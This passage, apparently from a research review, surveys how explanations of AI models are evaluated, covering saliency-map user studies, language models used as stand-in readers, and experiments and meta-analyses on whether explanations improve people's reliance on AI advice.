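Guided Backpropagation had the best scores overall, but people estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. However, participants saw the Grad-CAM maps on top of the original image, the LIME maps on a faint copy of it, and the Guided Backpropagation maps with no image behind them, although the originals also appeared separately above the maps. Grad-CAM may have helped more because its maps were easier to match with the picture.

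The same problem affects any comparison of whole methods, because a method determines what its maps look like as well as how faithful they are. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for documenting saliency methods, lists the amount of unnecessary highlighting and the presence of misleading visual patterns as separate properties. Suppose one method is more faithful than another but covers the picture in specks, while the other marks one clear patch. If readers do equally well with both, the specks may have cancelled out the benefit of greater faithfulness. To separate the effects, an experimenter has to vary correctness while keeping the appearance fixed, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* did.

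Kares and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also testing, within each method, whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. Of the 21 combinations of score and method, 12 showed a statistically significant relationship, but in 7 of those people did worse when the scores were better. For example, people did better with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that changed more when the image changed slightly, although researchers usually count such instability as a fault. The study used only 12 classes of images, and the analysis did not account for some being easier to judge than others, so it probably overstates the significance of these results. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated their correlations within each method, where differences between the photographs could similarly have hidden a relationship.

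### Rejecting explanations that misdescribe the model

Computational scores are most reliable as evidence when researchers know what the model must have used. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports a test on reviews randomly labelled positive or negative. The researchers changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model trained on these reviews labelled over 97 per cent correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. People sometimes read attention weights as an explanation of what a language model relied on, yet the articles received just 8.6 per cent of this model's total attention weight. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words, so spreading the weight evenly would have given them almost as much.

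A developer can reject that explanation without recruiting anyone, and a user study might have missed the fault if readers found it natural for a model to attend to words such as "wonderful". A method that passes such a test has avoided one serious failure, but the test does not show that the method will help people understand the model better, or that a method with a slightly higher score will help them more. Baer's experiment used four levels of correctness, and the unresolved comparison was between 85 and 100 per cent. Real methods could plausibly differ by that much. Nobody knows where current methods fall on that scale, because their measured correctness depends on which score the researcher chooses.

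## Language models as stand-in readers

Hase and Bansal's students made only 2,166 predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected about 406,000 pairs of predictions, with one prediction in each pair made with an explanation and the other without. This was feasible because they used simulator models, language models that take the place of people in a simulation test. A simulator model also starts afresh with every question, so its second score can't rise through practice, as a student's can.

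Researchers use language models as stand-in readers in two ways. Some ask the language model to predict what the explained model will do, then count its correct predictions, which is a behavioural test. Others ask it to rate explanations for clarity or trustworthiness, which imitates the self-report questionnaires given to people. A language model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

### Predicting the answer to a similar case

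In the test by Mayne and colleagues, a language model might read a description of a patient, judge whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. They use real records because artificial edits can produce patients who are medically implausible. A simulator model sees both descriptions and the answer for the first patient, and predicts the language model's answer for the second, first without the explanation and then with it.

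A simulator that is already right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain still possible. They call the result the *normalised simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a normalised gain of 34.7 per cent, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. Similar plain gains can produce very different normalised gains. A 10-point rise from 50 to 60 per cent is a normalised gain of 20 per cent, while a 12-point rise from 80 to 92 per cent is a normalised gain of 60 per cent. The measure is unreliable when simulators already do very well. If they start at 95 per cent, one more point of accuracy adds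 20 points to the normalised gain.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five simulators. (Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones.) These are seven of the 18 results:

| Explained model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | 95% interval |
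|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 9.1 to 13.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 33.5 to 37.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 34.3 to 39.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 32.3 to 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% | 31.2 to 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 25.6 to 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 26.1 to 30.7 |

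All 18 gains were clearly above zero. The table includes the lowest gain and the highest, which was for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but not among the commercial ones.

Some failures do not show in the averages. The normalised gain averaged only 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas, in which a driverless car must hit one group or another, compared with 42.8 per cent on diabetes. Explanations from six of the smaller models made the simulators worse at predicting those models' choices in the dilemmas, and for Gemma 3 12B the normalised gain was −30.4 per cent (−44.9 to −17.4). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car carry on into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

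Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. The rate was between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent for the ten models they list. This rate probably overstates the harm, because some simulators would have been wrong without the explanation too. Models also sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation of a single answer could predict. In the income data, explanations misled more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This is some evidence that the models were not concealing social bias.

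### Where the gain comes from

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the models' own explanations scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. They conclude that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. Different models may decide for similar reasons, in which case an outsider's explanation could be largely correct. Even so, a high normalised gain is weak evidence that a model has reported its internal process, unless the experimenter also tests an outsider's explanation.

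Some of the gain came from correcting a bias in the simulators. When the model being explained gave the same answer to both cases, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without explanations and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with them. Any text that argues for the original answer might have this effect, whatever reasons it contains. Telling simulators only how often the model changes its answer would be a useful control.

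The gain also depends on the simulator. Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker simulators and by about 5 for the two stronger ones, which were run on a smaller sample. The difference remains after normalising, with gains of roughly a third for the weaker simulators and a quarter for the stronger. All five ranked the models fairly similarly by how useful their explanations were, so a ranking may carry over to a new simulator even if the size of the gain does not.

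Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the same kind of test to compare different types of explanation. Three small open models each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage. A simulator, GPT-5 mini, saw the passage and the answer and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth turned feature attributions into sentences, either with a fixed template or by having a language model rewrite them, and compared them with the models' own rationales. The gains over 1,204 pairs of questions, in percentage points of exactly matching answers, were:

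| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Fluent prose helped the simulator far less than a stiff template that quoted a whole sentence. The quotation's large benefit is odd, because the simulator already had the passage and the quoted sentence concerned a different question. The quotation may have affected how the simulator worded its answers or how readily it predicted that the model would decline to answer, both of which affect exact-match scores.

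The step-by-step reasoning sometimes came close to answering the second question. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the simulator correctly switched from predicting a made-up date to predicting that the model would give no answer. Such reasoning gives information about the passage as well as the model. When Hong and Roth gave the simulator Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain still averaged 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama itself.

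In a second test, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with and without explanations in the training data. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. For the template explanations, gains in this test correlated weakly or negatively with gains in the first, although each correlation is based on only six values, from three models and two scores.

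Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations written for users (135 words on average) helped simulators more than their raw reasoning (722 words). The best type of explanation therefore seems to depend on the task, the length of the text and what counts as reasoning.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

*ConSim* (2025) proposed a simulation test for concept-based explanations of text classifiers. A simulator reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicts the outputs for 20 more. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier is wrong on half of the texts. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *ConSim*, reported serious problems with this kind of test. They repeated it with six datasets and four simulators, and also tested attributions and written rationales.

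Prompts that contained only the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples, produced scores above 70 per cent. Adding examples and explanations changed little. On average, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77 to 90 per cent of the time. For three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations generally added one to three points, and written rationales had no reliable effect. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse on average with every kind of explanation.

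The results on film reviews showed most clearly that the simulators were labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Their predictions matched the correct label almost every time but matched the classifier's output only 45 to 53 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to reproduce the classifier's output, even when their own label would differ, generally lowered their scores.

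The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", an American dental degree. Another method offered "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was *not* a dentist. Simulators averaged 71.2 per cent with both. Poché and colleagues found that explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and simulators could not easily work out the answer themselves.

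*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". To test that remedy, Poché and colleagues used the class's real name as the entire explanation. This did not help when the class names were visible. When they were hidden, it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real explanation method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

Suppose the bank's loan model labels its outputs "Class 0" and "Class 1", and an explanation links Class 0 to the word "refusal". The reader now knows what the label means and can guess the model's decisions from common sense about lending, but has learned nothing about how the model weighs income and debt. Real explanations can also reveal class names. A description full of dental words identifies the class almost as well as the word "dentist", so a method may rank highly when names are hidden partly because it gives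 clearer hints about them.

Poché and colleagues recommend including this naming trick as a baseline in any test with hidden class names. They also recommend testing more of the classifier's mistakes, choosing new or difficult tasks, using several capable simulators, and reporting each one's results with effect sizes. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. The strongest current models might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task without them. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest simulators were the most accurate without explanations and gained the least from them.

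### Rating explanations

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME. The model took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness. This produced 138,016 ratings.

To check them, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people online to rate explanations of a prediction about one telephone customer. They averaged the ratings of four text explanations on each of the eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of human and machine averages, and found a correlation of 0.693. That sounds like good agreement about which explanations are better, but it need not be. Take two invented explanations, A and B, and two of the qualities:

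| | People on A | People on B | Language model on A | Language model on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Transparency | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

People prefer A for both clarity and transparency, while the language model prefers B for both. Yet the rank correlation across the four pairs of scores is 0.6, because people and the model both rate clarity higher than transparency. The correlation of 0.693 could likewise come largely from differences between the qualities. Within single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, but each is based on four explanations and could easily be due to chance.

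The check also doesn't test the four roles separately, because Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the model's ratings across roles before comparing them with people's. GPT-5.4 gave lower marks for simplicity when it played an end user, but nobody knows whether real end users and developers would differ in the same way.

GPT-5.4 rated the faithfulness of explanations without being able to run the model being explained and check them. It received the explanation, the prediction, some of the inputs and the name of the explanation method, and it may have relied on what it had read about SHAP, which it rated the most faithful. For SHAP and LIME, its faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with a perturbation score. They correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 with measures of stability, possibly just because SHAP was both more stable than LIME and rated higher. People who see only the explanation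 can't check its faithfulness either, so even perfect agreement with them would not validate GPT-5.4's ratings.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable) from its utility and its faithfulness. Agreement with human ratings can validate a language model as a cheap way to estimate plausibility, but in *XAI-Arena* the evidence of agreement comes from only one customer. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using the model's ratings to decide which explanations deserve a human study, not to replace people.

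### Well-rated narratives that did not help

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether explanations that score well on quality also help with a task. A model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP values into short narratives. In an earlier study, language models had given narratives from the same procedure average marks of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5. The same two language models then acted as judges in five experiments covering 60 weeks:

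| The judge's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the model's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict whether the output rises, falls or stays similar when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error in a new week after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% |
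| Recognise a reliable prediction | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable prediction based on corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows belong to one experiment. The placebo was a real narrative about a different week, so it was as fluent as the genuine one but described the wrong prediction.

None of the first four experiments showed a significant benefit, but the intervals were too wide to rule one out. In the third, the odds of a correct prediction with a narrative could have been anywhere from 0.79 to 2.37 times the odds without one. The baseline was also hard to beat, since judges in most comparisons already had the SHAP values that the narratives put into words. An ordinary householder may need the prose more than a language model, which can easily read a table of numbers.

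The fifth experiment produced the study's strongest result. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the past consumption figures, making them too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, and generated new predictions, SHAP values and narratives. The narratives described the SHAP values as if nothing were wrong, and judges who read them spotted only half as many unreliable predictions. Average accuracy across normal and corrupted weeks fell from 62.5 to 56.7 per cent. The narratives may have been faithful to the model, because it was using the corrupted figures, but still have discouraged the judges from questioning its inputs.

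Lukassen and colleagues also argue that the mere presence of text made the judges more confident. In the placebo experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. These differences are small, and the placebo's narrowly missed significance. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the same data did not significantly change confidence.

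Since all the narratives came from a procedure that had been rated highly, the study can't show whether better-rated narratives are more useful than worse-rated ones. It does show that high quality ratings don't guarantee a benefit, at least for these judges. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would sway people even more easily, but they did not test this with people.

### What would justify replacing people

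For a behavioural benchmark, simulators should match people in how much explanations improve their accuracy. A simulator might match people's accuracy because both are good at guessing, yet respond to explanations quite differently. The January study by Hong and Roth gives reason for caution because explanations appeared to help language models far more than people, although the two groups did not answer under the same rules.

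A convincing comparison would give people and simulators the same items, information and choice of answers. It would need far more explanation methods than the six that Colin and colleagues compared. With 20 methods, a correlation of about 0.45 would be statistically significant. Some of the explanations should be deliberately wrong, and others should be placebos or merely name the class. If a simulator does better with an explanation that misleads people, or with one that leaks a label, its ranking of the methods can't stand in for people's ranking.

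Such a study is feasible. If people are right about 70 per cent of the time, measuring one method's gain to within three percentage points takes roughly 1,800 predictions with explanations and 1,800 without. Testing twenty methods against one shared group without explanations would take about 38,000 predictions, or 1,900 people making 20 each. The study would need somewhat more than this, because one person's predictions are not independent of each other. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited about twice as many people for their experiments on apartment prices.

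A good match between a simulator and human readers would justify using that simulator for similar tasks and readers. Matching students' predictions about film reviews would not validate a simulator that stands in for loan officers. A newer simulator would need its own check, since stronger simulators gain less from the same explanations. The human comparison is unnecessary only if the intended reader is a language model, such as one that monitors another model by reading its explanations. The experimenter can then test that monitor directly.

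## Experiments in which people decide with an AI's help

Someone who reads an explanation at work is usually trying to make a good decision, and predicting the model is at most a step towards that. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who predicted the model best did not use it any better. In a decision experiment, researchers therefore ask people a real question, such as whether a hotel review is fake, show them an AI's answer, and score what they decide. To find out whether explanations help, they compare people who see the AI's answer and an explanation with people who see only the answer.

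### What to count

*Decision accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. It can make a poor arrangement look good, because a person with an AI may do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Many researchers therefore look for *complementary performance*, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. An explanation is also useful if it halves the time per case without changing accuracy, but one that slows people down must improve their decisions enough to justify the delay.

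*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers disagree on how to measure it. Suppose a loan officer's first answer is wrong and she switches to the AI's correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that this outcome is called "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third. The review also found little research on whether these schemes are valid across domains.

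The most common measure is the share of cases in which people end up agreeing with correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that a person who agrees with correct advice may have had the same answer already, in which case she did not rely on the AI at all. They have people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and they count only the cases in which the person and the AI started out with different answers. This produces two ratios, which they call relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

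$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases where only the AI was right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct answers kept against the AI's advice}}{\text{cases where only the person was right}}$$

In plainer terms, RAIR measures correct switching and RSR measures correct resistance.

An example shows why both are necessary. A bank takes 100 old loans and knows which were repaid. It asks a loan officer to judge each application before and after seeing the AI's answer. Her first answers are right in 70 cases, and the AI is right in 80. She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her.

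| First answers | Cases | Finally right, without explanations | Finally right, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 80 |

With explanations, the officer's correct switching rises from 75 to 90 per cent, but her correct resistance falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Her accuracy rises by one case to 80, so a study that reported only accuracy would record a small improvement. She could have scored the same by copying the AI every time, and would have scored 90 if she had switched and resisted perfectly. She also catches half as many of the AI's mistakes as before, and the bank presumably employs her to catch them.

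The one-case gain also depends on the mix of cases. If the AI alone had been right in 10 cases and the officer alone in 20, the same changes in the two ratios would have reduced the number of correct decisions by about two and a half. Accuracy in one experiment is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy in a workplace where the AI and its users make different mistakes from those in the experiment.

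### Switching and resistance in practice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw LIME explanations that highlighted the most influential words. The AI normally classified about 86 per cent of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the test reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

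Explanations raised correct switching from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a result on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Correct resistance was 71.9 per cent without explanations and 69.5 per cent with them, not a significant difference. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not simply make people follow the AI more, because resistance would then have fallen significantly. The data are too imprecise to support this conclusion. Their test statistic implies a margin of error of about eight points, so resistance could have fallen by ten points, roughly as much as switching rose.

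The effect on accuracy was small. Without explanations, the AI's advice lowered people's accuracy by 1.6 points between their first and final answers, and with explanations it raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The difference between these changes was significant, but the two groups' final scores (53.9 and 56.3 per cent) did not differ significantly. People with explanations also did not do significantly better than they had alone, so there was no complementary performance.

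*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment that found much the same trade-off as in the loan example. People who saw explanations with similar examples switched correctly more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were very imprecise, and the reduction in resistance could have been anywhere from 1 to almost 25 per cent.

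*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on several types of data. It reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate recommendation for each type of data. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People may just have agreed with the AI slightly more often, which raises overall appropriate reliance if the AI is usually right.

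Some explanations may be better than others at persuading people in the right cases. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions with a computer's help and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. A person can check such evidence more easily than a list of the words that influenced the model, because the list can be accurate even when the answer is wrong.

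Asking for a first answer may change how people use the advice. In the third apartment-price experiment, where people recorded their own estimates before seeing the model's, those who saw the formula were no longer more likely to accept an inflated price. The two ratios describe people who have already given an answer, and a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis as soon as she opens the file may behave differently.

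### Whether prediction tests and ratings forecast decisions

Decision experiments are expensive, so a cheaper test that produced the same results would be useful. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether forward simulation or people's own ratings could serve as such a test. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75 per cent accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients.

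One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could expose a mistake. In one case, the AI misidentified apples and beets as avocados and bacon, an error anyone could see by comparing the list with the photograph.

In the prediction test, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision test, 65 other people saw the AI's answer and the explanation and judged the meal themselves. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation, in separate halves of the session:

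| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction test: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Decision test: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Decision test: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision test: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test did not favour either kind of explanation. In the decision test, people rated ingredient lists higher, trusted them more and found them more helpful. Yet they were considerably better at catching the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar meals, so choosing an explanation by its ratings would have let more errors through.

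Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but they can judge a meal while barely glancing at the explanation. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction test. Talking through each decision may have made them pay closer attention to the explanations.

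The experiments are better evidence against ratings than against prediction tests. Overall decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so the tie in the prediction test was a reasonable forecast of overall accuracy, but not of how well people would catch errors. Two kinds of explanation are too few to calculate how well one test's ranking predicts the other's. The main results are unlikely to be a fluke, though, because Buçinca and colleagues obtained them again when they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up.

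The decision test also gives some evidence for explanations. People with no AI were right 46 per cent of the time, people with only its answers 68 per cent, and people with answers and explanations 74 per cent. The difference between the last two was significant, but the significance test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. Only 19 of the 84 people were in the group that got answers without explanations. The simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time by itself, about as often as the people who got both its answers and explanations.

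People's confidence is no better a guide. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news with an AI's help. After they saw its predictions and explanations, their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, but their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50 per cent. They saw the predictions and explanations together, so the explanations may not have caused the rise. Sun compared people with and without explanations and found no effect on confidence. In that experiment, people who saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty were almost as confident when its advice was wrong (5.76 out of 7) as when it was right (5.80).

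### Explanations or a confidence figure

An AI can also signal doubt by stating how likely its answer is to be right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that an explanation should have to improve on this simpler aid. They also noticed a flaw in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In each, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so it would have done best deciding alone. In a study of fake reviews, people scored 51.1 per cent alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI, but the AI scored 87.0 per cent by itself. The meal experiment fits the same pattern.

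Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was right 84 per cent of the time for the reviews and 65 per cent for the logic questions. Participants learned whether they were right after every answer and earned bonuses for accuracy. For the reviews, they had to score higher than the AI to earn a bonus, so nobody could earn one by copying its answers.

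About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and a confidence figure, and the rest also saw an explanation. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, some also gave the case for its second choice, and "adaptive" explanations included the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, LIME or a human expert highlighted the text. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote all the explanations, based on an exam preparation book.

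Every team of a person and an AI scored higher than either did alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the AI 84 per cent, while people shown the AI's answer and confidence figure scored 89 per cent. People shown explanations for the AI's answer scored 88 per cent. None of the explanations significantly improved scores over the confidence figure in any task.

This tie hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation for the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But when the AI was wrong about book reviews, people with the explanation did about 5 per cent better than people with only the confidence figure. Most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing a few obvious errors, people stopped letting the explanations persuade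 them. A later reanalysis of the data separates losses in performance from relying on the AI too much or too little from losses due to not knowing when to rely on it.

Expert explanations made little difference to accuracy, but people liked them. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the expert version of the adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only a confidence figure. The expert explanations gave good arguments for the AI's answers but did not describe how the model had reached them. Since even these made little difference to accuracy, more faithful explanations might have done no better, though they could also have exposed faults that a good argument hides.

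Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran a similar comparison with explanations written by language models. In one experiment, students solved visual puzzles by working out which picture completed a pattern. In another, they answered LSAT logic questions. Each condition had 20 students, and each student answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right. The "confidence figure" here was a probability for every possible answer. An error counted as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's answer and found the right one:

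| What students saw with the AI's answer | Puzzles: agreed with correct AI | Puzzles: corrected AI errors | Logic: agreed with correct AI | Logic: corrected AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | not tested | not tested | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Nothing else | not in table | not in table | 62.5% | 27.5% |

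On the puzzles, students corrected 30 out of 80 errors with probabilities and 13 out of 80 with explanations. But the overall difference between the forms of support fell just short of significance (p = .055), and final accuracy did not differ significantly between them. Students working alone solved only 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, so some of those who failed to correct an error may have doubted the AI without knowing the right answer.

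The answers with explanations also came from a different AI than the answers with probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from 2025, gave the former, and DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, gave the latter. The researchers kept the number of errors the same, but the two models may have made different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to catch than others.

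On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 produced the answers, probabilities and language-model explanations. Students who saw the explanations scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0 per cent for those who saw probabilities. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60 per cent. Their advantage in accuracy was clearly significant, but the evidence on corrected errors is less certain. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both measures, and one of the two may be a copying mistake.

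Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument, but that a reader has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Another likely reason is that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions, so the figures offered little warning, while DCNet's probabilities on the puzzles were more spread out. A confidence figure is therefore a good alternative to an explanation only when the AI tends to be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

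In an earlier experiment with the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then an explanation. The students' accuracy was 37.0 per cent before any help, 49.8 per cent after the answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

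### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines many experiments and may detect an effect that each one is too small to show. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They found 74 suitable papers with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. (An effect size is one comparison, and an experiment with several conditions supplies several.)

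To combine different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is average performance and $s$ is the standard deviation across people. If people's scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the team does 2.3 points worse than the baseline.

On average, teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (95 per cent interval for *g* −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). Teams outperformed both members when the person alone was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

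Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one study that used the same interface and pool of participants. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. At classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. They suggest the results differ because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

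In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence figures from the AI made a significant difference to the results. They suggest that researchers should spend less time on both. The finding is weaker than that advice implies, because the analysis compared experiments that included explanations with other experiments that did not. These also differed in their tasks, AIs and participants' skill, and nearly all the variation in the results came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Averaging could also hide the benefit of one helpful type of explanation among several useless ones.

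A more direct approach is to compare people given AI advice and explanations with people given only the advice. An earlier meta-analysis, also led by Schemmer (2022), did this and found no benefit from explanations, although people with explained advice did better than people with no AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of the same question, reports that explanations based on feature importance rarely lead to complementary performance or appropriate reliance. It argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

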